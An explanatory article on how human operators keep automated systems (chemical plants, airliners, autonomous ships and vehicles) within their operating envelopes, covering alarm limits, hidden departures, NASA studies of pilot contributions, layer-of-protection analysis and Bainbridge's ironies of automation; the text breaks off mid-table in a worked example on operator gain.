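# Human operators and the operating envelope: how people keep automated systems within their designed limits, and how automation can erode the skill to do so

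## What is an operating envelope, and what takes a system out of it?

The operating envelope of a system such as a chemical plant, an airliner, a power grid or a driverless taxi is the range of states and conditions in which engineers designed it to run safely and showed that it does. The states include the temperature in a vessel or the speed of an aircraft. The conditions include the weather, the quality of the raw material and the number of people on shift. Human operators help keep the system inside this range, and their employers expect them to act when something happens that the designers didn't foresee. Automation now does much of the operators' routine work. But operators learned and maintained the skills they need in unusual situations by doing that work, so automation can make ordinary running safer and still leave people less able to step in when they have to.

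A departure occurs when a system or the conditions around it move outside the envelope. How much warning an operator gets depends on how the envelope is built.

### Limits inside limits

In Chemical Processing's *Heed the Warning*, Chris Stearns of Honeywell, a maker of control systems, describes the envelope as a set of boundary limits beyond which equipment is at risk. A single measured quantity usually has several limits, one outside another. In an invented example, a reaction in a heated vessel gives off heat, and cooling water carries it away.

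| Level | Temperature | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 150 °C | The automatic controller adjusts the cooling to hold this value |
| Normal range | 145–155 °C | Ordinary variation; nobody needs to act |
| Alarm | 160 °C | A signal calls on the operator to find the cause and correct it |
| Automatic trip | 170 °C | A separate safety system stops the feed and opens the cooling fully |
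| Safe operating limit | 180 °C | Beyond this value nobody can vouch for safety |
| Design limit | 200 °C | Beyond this value the vessel itself may fail |

The upper edge of this vessel's envelope is 180 °C. The alarm and the trip are both set below that temperature to prevent a departure from the envelope. A temperature of 163 °C is abnormal but not yet a departure. *Writing in the Margins* (2021), a conference paper on chemical process safety, deals with this zone, where a plant has passed its normal limits and engineers need to know how far past them it can temporarily run. The 10 °C between the trip and the safe limit allows for heat that keeps building after the feed stops and for the delay before thermometers register the liquid's temperature. The further 20 °C up to the design limit is generous. According to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*,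 many processes have no such buffer, and harm becomes possible at the safe limit itself.

The time each temperature gap gives the operator depends on how fast the temperature is rising. At a steady r degrees a minute, the operator has (170 − 160)/r minutes between alarm and trip. At 1 °C a minute, that is ten minutes, enough to compare a second thermometer, check the cooling-water flow and open a bypass valve. At 5 °C a minute, it is two minutes. If extra cooling takes three minutes to work, the operator has seven minutes to decide during the slower rise, but during the faster one it is already too late to prevent the trip when the alarm sounds.

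Assuming a steady rise is also optimistic, because many reactions give off heat faster as they get hotter. Suppose the temperature is rising at 1 °C a minute when it passes 160 °C, and that this rate doubles with every further 10 °C. The interval between alarm and trip shrinks from ten minutes to 5/ln 2, or about 7.2 minutes. Without a working trip, the temperature would rise the next ten degrees, to the safe limit, in about 3.6 minutes.

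Real plants have more limits than the example. Perez (2016), in *Pushing Process Limits Without Compromising Safety*, describes the limits on the pressure in one vessel. When the pressure rises above the best operating range, a high alarm sounds, and then a valve automatically vents gas to a flare, which loses product. If the pressure keeps rising, a second alarm warns of a coming shutdown, the safety system shuts the process down, and then a relief valve opens at the maximum allowable working pressure. The vessel's mechanical limit is far above all of these. Plants lose little production at the lower limits but a lot at the higher ones, which is one reason they want an operator to deal with a problem early.

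The limits only work if they stay in order. Perez cites a rule that no high-pressure alarm may be set above 90 percent of the pressure at which the relief valve opens. In practice, he writes, the limits are scattered across several databases and paper files, staff can easily change alarm settings, and investigators have traced accidents to improper changes. Stearns likewise wants software to catch any alarm set higher than the trip it should precede. Both men worked for companies that sell such software, so they may exaggerate the disorder, but the fault they describe is easy to picture. In the temperature example, an alarm moved to 172 °C would leave the operator no time to respond.

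An alarm also has to stand out from the others. Old control panels carried about 120 alarms, because each one needed its own wiring and engineers had to justify the cost. Perez writes that once computers made extra alarms free, operators began to receive thousands a day, and in some upsets thousands within minutes. The operator in the example can use the ten minutes only if they notice this alarm among the rest.

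### What US law requires

In the United States, the federal regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) requires plants that handle dangerous chemicals to write down their operating limits. It covers processes with listed chemicals above set quantities and, with some exceptions, those with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gas or liquid.

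Employers must record safe operating limits in two places. Their technical file must contain upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and an evaluation of the consequences of deviating from them. Their written operating procedures must repeat the limits for operators, along with the consequences of a deviation and the steps to correct or avoid it. The procedures must also state the conditions that require an emergency shutdown and assign that shutdown to qualified operators.

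The rule leaves the numbers to the employer. Guidance from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, describes limits beyond which conditions count as an upset, and lets employers estimate the consequences qualitatively. The rule is even looser about operator training. Employers must give refresher training at least every three years to assure that each operator understands and adheres to the current procedures, and must record how they verified that the operator understood the training. These training provisions contain no recency requirement, which is a rule that someone must have performed a task recently to remain authorised to do it. An operator can satisfy them without having carried out an emergency shutdown, in a plant or a simulator, for many years.

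### Envelopes in the air, in reactors, on roads and at sea

The limits of an operating envelope can depend on one another, so listing them separately is not enough. Engineers draw an aircraft's flight envelope, for example, as a region on a chart, with airspeed on one axis and load factor (the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight) on the other. Below a certain speed the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, and too much speed or load may damage the structure. The stalling speed rises with the square root of the load factor. A level turn at 60 degrees of bank doubles the load factor, so an aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in straight flight stalls at about 170 in that turn. At 150 knots, the aircraft is safe in straight flight but outside the envelope in the turn, so the pilot cannot judge from the airspeed indicator alone whether it is within its limits.

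Nuclear engineers use the term "operational limits and conditions". In the United States, these include safety limits on quantities such as reactor pressure, settings for the automatic protection that must act before the process reaches a safety limit, and conditions on equipment, such as how many emergency generators must be ready to start. If a required generator fails, the crew must repair it within a fixed time or take the action specified in the licence, often a shutdown, even if the core's pressure and temperature have not changed.

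Most of an automated vehicle's operating envelope consists of conditions outside the vehicle. The usual term for these limits is operational design domain (ODD), from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary. It means the operating conditions that a driving automation system, or one of its features, is specifically designed for. The British standards body BSI's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One is a feature that drives only on controlled-access motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with well-kept lane markings. The other is a vehicle that stays within a fixed area and drives only in daylight, at no more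 than 25 miles per hour.

Developers have to show that a vehicle drives safely inside its domain and that it can respond when it leaves. According to the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, *Defining the operating environment*, the vehicle must detect when the conditions no longer hold, then either hand control back to a human driver or reach a condition of minimum risk, such as a stop at the roadside. Where developers cannot show enough safety within the domain, they may have to narrow it. A car with no driver aboard can only stop or get remote help. On 24 June 2026, a UN agency announced the adoption of the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

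The shipping industry has developed the idea most fully, and its definition includes the human operator. The ISO vocabulary *Ships and marine technology* (ISO/TS 23860, 2022) defines an autonomous ship's operational envelope as the conditions "and related operator control modes" the ship is designed for, including all tolerable events. A tolerable event is one for which the designers have prepared a response that keeps the ship inside the envelope. The notes include heavy weather, damage and even operator errors as tolerable events. ISO's committee drew on the operational design domain but chose another name, partly because its concept also covers operation under human control. ISO still lists this first edition, from May 2022, as current.

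The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has since built the concept into its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect for cargo ships on 1 July, but it is not yet binding. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), a working group will prepare a trial phase from December 2026, and IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, for entry into force in January 2032.

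The code distinguishes the envelope of the whole ship from the operational design domains of the systems aboard. Suppose a ship has a camera lookout designed for visibility of two miles or more, and fog cuts visibility to one mile. The camera system has left its design domain. If radar and a remote operator can together keep the lookout, the ship as a whole is still inside its envelope, in what the code calls a degraded state. If they cannot, the ship should enter a fallback state that its designers chose beforehand, such as holding its position. If the ship deviates beyond the fallback state too, the crew or the shore centre turns to a contingency plan. A ship is in an unsafe state if a fault has taken it outside its envelope and it is not in a fallback state.

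### Departures with and without a warning

Both people and equipment can take a system out of its envelope. Stearns cites studies by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group, in which workers' actions caused 42 percent of upsets in processing plants and equipment problems caused 36 percent. Half of the equipment problems came from equipment that was already running outside its envelope. His article doesn't give the years or the number of plants, and the percentages don't account for upsets that operators prevented. The cause of an upset also doesn't determine whether the instruments show anything, which matters most to the person on shift.

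In a measured departure, a quantity that someone monitors crosses a limit. The vessel's temperature passes 180 °C, or the wind exceeds the speed that engineers designed the ship to withstand. The successive alarms and trips respond to this kind of departure. The cause may be a failed pump, a mistaken setting or commercial pressure to run close to the limits, but in each case the change shows on the screen.

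In a hidden departure, the situation breaks an assumption of the design while every reading looks normal. Suppose a supplier changes its process, and the raw material for the vessel now contains an impurity that makes the mixture decompose at 155 °C. The thermometer reads 152 °C, but no alarm sounds because the limit is still 180 °C, which was right for the old material. A fouled thermometer that shows 150 °C whatever the actual temperature also hides a departure, as does a poor display. Before the explosion at the Texas City refinery in 2005, as Perez quotes the US Chemical Safety Board, the control board did not give operators adequate information on the imbalance between the flows into and out of a tower, and so did not alert them to a dangerously high level of liquid.

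The main formal defence against hidden departures is paperwork completed in advance. Under 29 CFR 1910.119, an employer who wants to change chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures must first consider the technical basis of the change and its effect on safety, and must inform and train the operators before start-up. This process covers only changes that somebody knows about. If a supplier's material contains an unreported impurity, the plant depends on someone noticing that the cooling valve is open unusually wide compared with last week.

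Hidden departures are even harder to see when part of the system has learned its behaviour from data. An engineer who writes a control rule by hand forgets some of the assumptions behind it, but a colleague can find them by reading the rule. If a neural network trained on three years of plant records sets the cooling flow in the vessel instead, its assumptions are whatever those records had in common, and nobody has a list of them. If every batch in the records came from one supplier and purity never varied, constant purity is one of those assumptions, but nobody will find it by reading the network's millions of numerical weights.

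Checking that each input lies within its past range does not solve this, because the combination of inputs can still be new. Ten measured quantities, each divided into ten bands, give ten billion possible combinations. Three years of records at one a minute contain about 1.6 million entries, so they can cover at most about one in 6,000 of the combinations. Most of the others never occur in a real plant, because temperature, pressure and flow move together. But a fault often stops them from moving together, which can produce a new combination of ordinary readings. When that happens, the network still outputs a valve position in its usual form.

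Developers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and under the IMO code autonomous systems should be able to detect whether they are operating within their design domain. This is feasible for conditions that somebody thought to list, such as wind speed and wave height, but much harder for the rest. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) make a broader version of this argument about power, water and transport networks. They argue that designers typically build AI systems to handle uncertainty that statistics can represent, whereas a crisis brings cascading failures and surprises outside the modelling assumptions. In a truly new situation, they write, a system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Their position paper has no experiments of its own, so it gives reasons to expect the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

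### Who has control, and when it changes hands

How an operator responds when a system leaves its envelope depends on what the operator was doing beforehand. Under manual control, the operator works continuously, for example by reading the temperature, comparing it with the target, moving the valve and watching what happens. Under supervisory control, automation does this work while the operator sets goals, monitors and intervenes. According to Perez, an operator in this role at a plant console adjusts the process to make it run better while all is well, and takes over to correct an upset that exceeds what the automation can handle.

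ISO's vocabulary lists four modes for the operators of an autonomous ship, which differ in how far the operators intervene. In monitoring, they watch without intervening. In strategic control, they issue standing instructions to a fleet. In tactical control, they change something the automation works with, such as the minimum distance to other ships, and let it plan the manoeuvre. In direct control, they set a specific function themselves, for instance by moving a waypoint. Sharma and Pursiainen also distinguish a supervisor, who can interrupt and take back control of a system that otherwise keeps running, from a gatekeeper, without whose approval the system cannot proceed.

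A takeover is the moment when a person resumes control from automation. In a measured departure, an alarm usually sounds or the car prompts its driver to steer, and the question is whether the person has enough time to take over. In a hidden departure, the operator gets no such request and has to notice that something is wrong, doubt a system whose displays all look right, and take control unprompted. An automatic safe stop helps with the departures its designers equipped it to detect.

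Under the IMO code, crew and remote operators should always be ready and competent to step in for any autonomous function without the task suffering, and they should have enough time and information to do so. The code also makes the allocation of tasks between humans and automation part of the ship's operational envelope. The operator's ability is therefore one of the conditions under which such a ship is safe. If the designers counted on a person who could navigate the ship through fog manually, and the person on watch has lost that skill or never had it, the ship is already outside its envelope, even though no instrument aboard will show it.

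## How do operators keep a system inside its envelope, and how much does it matter?

Most of what operators do to keep a system inside its envelope happens while nothing is wrong. They watch where a quantity is heading, adjust it early, work around equipment that has begun to fail, and decide when to abandon a plan. Investigators write long reports on plane crashes and plant explosions, but hardly anyone records routine actions such as opening a valve a little early, so it is hard to say how many accidents this work prevents.

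### The work between alarms

Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, tried to document this work for NASA. They interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at a US airport, asking each to describe a specific unplanned event and their response. They put similar questions to 12 air traffic controllers, who averaged 33 years' experience. Then they looked for signs of the same habits in flight recorder data.

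Much of what the pilots described was anticipation. They compared the fuel, time and space they had left with what they expected to need, and looked for ways to gain time if the two were getting close. They prepared an alternative in advance and decided what would make them switch to it. They also listened to other crews on the shared radio frequency. Pilots who had hit a bird announced it there, which added to their own work and helped only the controllers and the aircraft behind them.

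To anticipate problems in a plant, operators often have to watch something other than the quantity that has the alarm. In the earlier example, an automatic controller holds a heated vessel at 150 °C. Suppose deposits are slowly blocking the vessel's cooling pipes. The temperature stays at 150 °C, but the cooling valve is 40 percent open on Monday, 46 percent on Tuesday and 52 percent on Wednesday. At that rate, the valve will be fully open ten days after the first reading, and the controller will be unable to add more cooling. An operator who follows the valve position can get the pipes cleaned during the first week, instead of learning of the problem when the temperature starts to climb.

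Small corrections are easier to find in flight data. Airlines flag any flight that is too fast as it descends through 1,000 feet, because excess speed there is one sign of an unstable approach to landing. Holbrook and colleagues trained a neural network on 500 flagged flights and 500 unflagged ones to recognise patterns earlier in the descent that tend to lead to the flag. They then searched the unflagged flights for cases where the network's risk score rose and then fell. On one flight, the crew had selected a higher speed than was usual at that point. When they selected a lower one, the nose came up slightly, the aircraft slowed and the score dropped sharply. On another, the aircraft was descending unusually fast and gaining speed. The pilot reduced the rate of descent and the speed levelled off, still high but not high enough to trigger the flag.

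These two flights illustrate the method but don't show how common such corrections are. Flight recorder data also can't show whether the pilot anticipated a problem or was simply carrying out the next step of the descent. The pilots avoided a speed flag, which is much less serious than an accident.

Operators also choose when to do things. Before take-off, pilots must check that the rudder and the other control surfaces move fully, but they can pick the moment. In 980 departures from Barcelona, Holbrook and colleagues found that nearly half the crews made the check at the same turn, where they joined the taxiway beside the runway. The researchers suggest that pilots can see the queue from there and no longer have to find their way, so they have attention to spare. Airlines don't explicitly teach this sort of timing, and pilots learn it from experience.

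Operators' work is more obvious when equipment is faulty. Holbrook and colleagues cite a 2013 finding by a US working group of regulators and industry that crews have to intervene because of a malfunction on 20 percent of flights. Crews mostly recover without disruption. But compensating for a fault works only while the operators know about it. If everyone on a shift knows that a thermometer reads three degrees low and allows for it, the plant runs well until someone who doesn't know takes over.

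Operators also fill gaps in procedures. Nine of the twelve controllers said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no rule or procedure specified, and seven said they did so daily. The researchers had first given them a presentation on resilience, the ability to keep a system working by adjusting to change, which may have inflated their answers. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier study of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, cited by Holbrook and colleagues. Only 12.4 percent kept fully to the published arrival route, meaning within 300 feet of its altitude restrictions and a mile of its centreline. Billman, Hobbs and colleagues surveyed groups of 25 and 65 airline pilots for *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II* and likewise found that relatively few flights went exactly as planned. Neither result shows whether crews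 departed from the plan to avoid a thunderstorm, because a controller told them to, out of habit, or for some other reason.

Finally, operators decide when to stop. Pilots told the NASA team about breaking off a landing because the aircraft ahead was still on the runway, and about landing elsewhere because of weather. Stopping isn't always the safe choice. As Holbrook and colleagues point out, whether a pilot should reject a take-off depends on the circumstances, and a late rejection can send the aircraft off the end of the runway. Shutting down a chemical plant interrupts production, and restarting the plant is one of the more dangerous parts of running it.

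### How ordinary work drifts towards the limit

Stopping early and running with wide margins both cost money. Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) modelled how such costs affect a workplace over time. He had spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, first through control systems and then through the people who ran them.

He pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the work costs more than the company can afford. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, it takes more effort than people will put in. Beyond the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, people may have an accident if they cannot get back.

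Between these boundaries people have a good deal of freedom, because no instruction can settle every detail. They experiment and adapt to the day's conditions, so the work varies. Rasmussen compares this variation to the random movement of molecules in a gas, but two pressures give it a direction. Managers push for lower costs, which moves work away from economic failure, and workers find easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures move work towards the boundary of acceptable performance. Safety campaigns push the other way, but Rasmussen thinks they work only while somebody keeps them up.

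A small drift can matter a lot when it combines with random variation. Suppose the vessel makes slightly more product when it runs hotter, and its peak temperature is normally distributed across batches with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the average peak is 150 °C, the 160 °C alarm is five standard deviations away, and about one batch in 3.5 million reaches it. If the staff let the average rise to 154 °C, about one batch in 740 reaches it, and at 156 °C about one in 44 does. Each added degree brings in a little more money, and the last two feel no different to the staff from the earlier ones.

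In most hazardous plants, layers of protection hide the drift. When somebody weakens one layer, the others still prevent an accident, so nobody notices that the safety margin has shrunk. How far one person can safely go also depends on what other people have done to the other layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Staff in separate parts of the business had made their own decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking with cost in mind, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen thought that preventing the final mistake would have achieved little, because some other ordinary variation would have triggered the accident later.

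He therefore distrusts some familiar remedies, such as only widening the margin, because people are likely to adapt and use it up. He recommends identifying the boundaries of safe operation, making them visible to the people doing the work, and giving those people the chance to learn to cope near them.

Besides Zeebrugge, Rasmussen cites Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, all of them disasters. Workplaces that drifted some way and then pulled back don't appear in court reports, so we can't learn from his cases how common drift is or how fast it happens. The model is also hard to apply while the work is going on. A pilot who leaves the published route may be making a sensible adjustment or taking a shortcut that will one day cause a crash, and it is hard to tell which from the outcome because both flights usually land safely.

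### When operators cause the departure

Operators also take systems out of their envelopes, and some designers conclude that the safest course is to need fewer operators. According to a widely repeated estimate, investigators have blamed human error for 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents. Holbrook and colleagues quote a 2016 plan for city air taxis in which the ride-hailing company Uber named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths. Uber concluded that operators of such aircraft would want to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. In the processing plants that Stearns described, workers' actions caused more upsets than equipment did.

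The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180, is a strong example for this side. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's final report (2007), operators were restarting a unit with a 170-foot distillation tower. They pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without draining any, although the start-up procedure required it. When the pressure rose, they opened the drain, but this made matters worse because the hot liquid leaving the tower heated the liquid coming in. Liquid spilled over the top and passed through the relief valves into a drum whose stack was open to the air. It erupted from the stack, formed a vapour cloud and ignited.

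The Board also reported that the level instrument covered only the bottom of the tower, and that its reading slowly fell once the liquid had risen far above that range. A separate high-level alarm didn't sound. The control-room display, as Perez noted, did not adequately show the imbalance between flow in and flow out. Operators had overfilled the tower in most earlier start-ups because they feared that too low a level would damage the furnace, and managers had not investigated. Some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The Board traced much of this to years of cost-cutting at the refinery and in the company that owned it.

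The operators caused the departure in the sense that a different action at the valve would have prevented it. But an automatic controller that relied on the same level instrument would have had the same false reading. As Rasmussen writes, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." The habit of overfilling also fits his model well. It made start-up easier and had been repeated many times without bad consequences, and the instruments didn't show operators where the boundary was.

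Rasmussen gives another reason to be careful with the 70 to 80 percent figure. He argues that people at work can never follow every rule to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by obeying all of them. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice, but the statistics don't include the same practice on days without an accident.

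### NASA's estimate of 157,000 to one

NASA researchers have also tried to count the times pilots keep a flight safe. *Exploring methods to collect and analyze data on human contributions to aviation safety* (Holbrook, 2021) estimates that pilots step in and do this more than 157,000 times for each accident in which pilot error plays a part. *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?* (Barshi, 2025), a set of slides for a NASA webinar, gives the full calculation. It starts with the 244 million flights that jet airliners made worldwide from 2007 to 2016. Of these, 388 ended in an accident, which Holbrook defines as the loss of the aircraft, at least one death, or both. The calculation then applies two percentages from other work. Crews manage a malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights, and human error plays a part in 80 percent of accidents.

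| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| "Human intervention" | 48,799,922 (crew managed a malfunction) | 310 (human error implicated) |
| No "human intervention" | 195,199,690 | 78 |
| Total | 243,999,612 | 388 |

The arithmetic is right, since 48,799,922 divided by 310 is about 157,400. The inputs are rough, but better ones would not weaken NASA's case. Baker, Qiang and colleagues examined 558 mishaps of US air carriers and found that the share involving pilot error fell from 42 percent in 1983–87 to 25 percent in 1998–2002. Those mishaps are not the same set of events as Holbrook's accidents, but if 25 percent were the right figure, human error would account for only 97 of the 388 accidents and the ratio would rise to about 500,000 to one. The 20 percent is more doubtful, because it comes from observers' audits of normal flights and Holbrook applies it to every jet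 flight in the world. Halving it would still give a ratio of almost 79,000 to one.

The problem is that "human intervention" has two meanings in the top row of the table. For safe flights, it means that the crew dealt with a malfunction, however minor, while for accidents it means that somebody made an error that ended in an accident. Crews also make errors on flights that land safely, but they or their colleagues catch nearly all of them. If, hypothetically, crews made an error on 20 percent of normal flights, errors would be as common as interventions. The ratio is so high because it compares all interventions with only the errors that ended in accidents.

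Only some of the malfunctions that crews manage would end in an accident if nobody acted. Others would cause a delay or an uncomfortable cabin, or a backup system would deal with them. If *p* is the share that would have ended in an accident without the crew's action, crews averted 48.8 million × *p* accidents in ten years. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, that is about 48,800 accidents, or 157 for each of the 310 in which human error played a part. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, it is about 4,900, or 16 for each. The number averted equals the number involving human error when *p* is about 1 in 157,000.

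Read this way, NASA's number gives a break-even point. If one malfunction in 157,000 would have been fatal with nobody flying the aircraft, pilots prevent as many accidents as human error contributes to. It is hard to believe that the real proportion is lower than that, and the estimate also leaves out everything pilots do about weather and traffic. There is therefore good reason to think that pilots prevent far more accidents than they cause, but we don't know how many more because nobody has measured *p*.

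Designers are choosing between a pilot and automation built to handle the same malfunctions. They couldn't make that choice from even a good value of *p*, because it compares a pilot with an empty cockpit. They need to know how many accidents a pilot would prevent that the automation would not, minus the number the automation would prevent that a pilot would not. Holbrook and colleagues make a good point in reply to Uber, that a company which has studied only pilots' errors doesn't know which of their useful actions its automation must replace.

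Barshi goes further than Holbrook and proposes a ratio of 628,865 to one as closer to operational reality. He divides all 243,999,612 safe flights by all 388 accidents because he argues that human capabilities lie behind every success and human limitations behind every accident. This is the inverse of the ordinary accident rate, and it doesn't measure anything specific to pilots. The NASA team also presented the 157,000 figure to pilots in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union that campaigns against smaller flight crews. The article accurately describes the calculation as a thought exercise.

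### What a second pilot adds

An experiment can better estimate what a pilot contributes by removing one from the cockpit. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues report part of a study that NASA ran with the US Federal Aviation Administration. They note that little or no quantitative data exists on how many accidents crews avert. Thirty-six pilots from five airlines, paired into 18 crews, flew from Denver to Albuquerque in a Boeing 737-800 simulator of the standard that airlines use for training. The researchers gave them six different failures and varied the number of pilots on duty. In some runs both pilots were at the controls, and in others one pilot flew alone throughout. In the rest, the captain was resting when the failure began, unable to see or hear the cockpit, and returned two minutes after the first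 warning.

One failure was a leak in one of the aircraft's hydraulic systems, which help move the control surfaces, landing gear and brakes. Warning lights came on, and the autopilot disconnected if it was the one that depended on the leaking system. There were six runs with each crew arrangement. Two pilots together started the right checklist after 0.9 minutes on average, compared with 2.9 and 3.4 minutes for the other two groups, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). For crews with a resting captain, most of the delay came from the enforced two-minute absence. Pilots flying alone were slower because they had to fly by hand at first while they looked for the checklist. Once crews had started it, the three groups didn't differ significantly in how long they took to finish.

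All 18 flights landed safely, but two of the pilots who flew alone lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One chose the wrong autopilot mode while preparing to circle and dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he noticed. The other was working through checklists when the automatic throttle reduced power and the aircraft began to descend. He had clearance for the descent but hadn't meant to start it, and the aircraft lost 12,000 feet over nearly ten minutes before he engaged the second autopilot. Either pilot could have kept his eyes on the flight instruments if he'd had a colleague to read the checklist.

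The results were less clear-cut for a harder failure, which Kramer, Etherington and colleagues describe in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*. When the shaft driving one of the aircraft's generators broke, several warning lights came on at once, and three checklists seemed to apply. The crew needed the one that told them to disconnect the drive, which prevents further damage and possibly an engine fire. Four of the six two-pilot crews completed that checklist before landing, compared with two of the six crews with a resting captain and two of the six pilots flying alone. One of the pilots flying alone was so busy that he ran no checklist.

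With groups this small, the difference is only weak evidence that crew size matters. If crew size had no effect, two-pilot crews would still, by chance, have four or more of the eight successes in the 18 runs about one time in five.

The same failure also led some crews to lose cabin pressure, even with a second pilot present. When one generator fails, the aircraft automatically switches off some equipment to save power without alerting the crew, and pilots' training doesn't usually cover how it does this. The units that supply the cabin with pressurised air then shut down at unpredictable moments, and someone has to keep resetting them. Seven of the 18 crews failed to do so and lost cabin pressure, including three of the lone pilots and two of the full crews. Only two of the seven put on their oxygen masks, although the rules required it. For one crew that didn't, the cabin warning sounded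 at 15,420 feet, and they took more than three and a half minutes to descend to 10,000.

The experiment measured the value of a second pilot in an aircraft designed for two. It didn't compare pilots with automation that could handle the failures itself, so it doesn't supply the missing *p*. It does show what a crew contributes when equipment fails. One pilot has to keep flying while the other works out what has broken, and the automation may drop out just as both jobs begin. The experiment also shows that skilled, currently qualified pilots often miss faults that the aircraft's systems don't identify.

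### The operator as a number in a safety analysis

Chemical engineers' estimate of how much the operator contributes to safety is much smaller than NASA's 157,000, and they use it to decide how much other protection a plant needs. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), they multiply the frequency of a dangerous upset by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it.

In an invented example, the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years on average, which engineers call 0.1 demands a year. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten. A relief valve should then open, and it fails one time in a hundred. The vessel bursts at a rate of

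0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or once in 10,000 years. Now suppose the operator is out of practice and fails half the time. The rate becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years, which is five times worse. To get back to the original figure with the same operator, the company would need a relief valve that fails only one time in 500.

The one-in-ten failure rate in the example is also the rate usually assumed in practice. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, the American engineers' body that published the standard handbook on the method, accepts it only if the alarm is clear, the response is simple and written down, the operator is trained, and there is enough time to respond. Similarly, under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, an ordinary control system, including its alarms, may count for at most a tenfold reduction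 in risk.

Engineers apply this credit by convention across many plants rather than deriving it from the people on a particular shift. It stays at 0.1 whether those people dealt with such an alarm last month or have never seen one. The plant's own records are little help in checking it. At one demand every ten years, 30 years of records contain about three demands, and operators who fail half the time would still handle all three correctly one time in eight.

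Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the safeguards fail independently of one another and of whatever started the upset. That assumption failed at Texas City, where the faulty level reading both helped to start the upset and misled the operators. Suppose a bad instrument hides the problem in 5 percent of demands. The operator then fails in all of those cases and in a tenth of the rest, so the probability of failure is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, instead of 0.1.

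Upsets that the operator caused introduce a larger error into the calculation. Someone who has misunderstood the state of the plant may well misunderstand the alarm too. If operators start 40 percent of the upsets, close to the share Stearns reported, and respond wrongly to half of those and 10 percent of the rest, their overall failure rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26. The vessel's risk is then 2.6 times what the engineer calculated. Careful analysts therefore give no credit for a response by the person whose mistake began the upset.

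The calculation counts only what operators do after the alarm sounds, so it leaves out most of the work that the NASA team recorded. Operators' earlier work, such as noticing that the cooling valve is opening wider each day, helps keep demands down to 0.1 a year, but that rate looks like a property of the equipment. Suppose operators in the example lose the habit of catching problems early and some of their skill in an emergency, so that demands rise from 0.1 to 0.3 a year and the operators fail half the time. The vessel now bursts at a rate of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0015 a year, fifteen times the original figure. An engineer who corrected only for the worse alarm response would calculate a fivefold increase.

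## Why does less routine involvement weaken the response to unexpected events?

The operators in that last calculation became worse both at catching problems early and at responding to the alarm. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation can cause both. She describes designers who think operators are unreliable and try to do without them. They automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, often with little support. Most of those tasks involve monitoring the automation and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argues that people can do this well only if they have been controlling the process themselves, which they no longer do once it is automated.

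### Manual skill: gain and timing

Bainbridge's first example is the routine job of moving a process from one steady value to another. An experienced operator makes very few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly and quickly to the new value. With an inexperienced operator, it swings back and forth around the target. Much of the difference lies in timing and in gain, which is how large a correction the operator makes for an error of a given size. Bainbridge writes that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially timing and gain. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore control the process like a beginner.

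A small invented model shows how much gain matters. Suppose the automatic controller on the heated vessel has failed, and an operator is adjusting the cooling by hand to bring the temperature back to 150 °C. The error is the number of degrees above that target. The operator sees each error one reading late, so each correction responds to the previous error instead of the current one:

next error = current error − *g* × previous error

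Here *g* is the operator's gain. The table starts from two readings of 160 °C, which are errors of 10.

| Reading | *g* = 0.25 | *g* = 0.9 | *g* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | −8.0 | −12.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | −8.9 | −10.9 |
| 6 | 1.9 | −1.7 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 14.3 |
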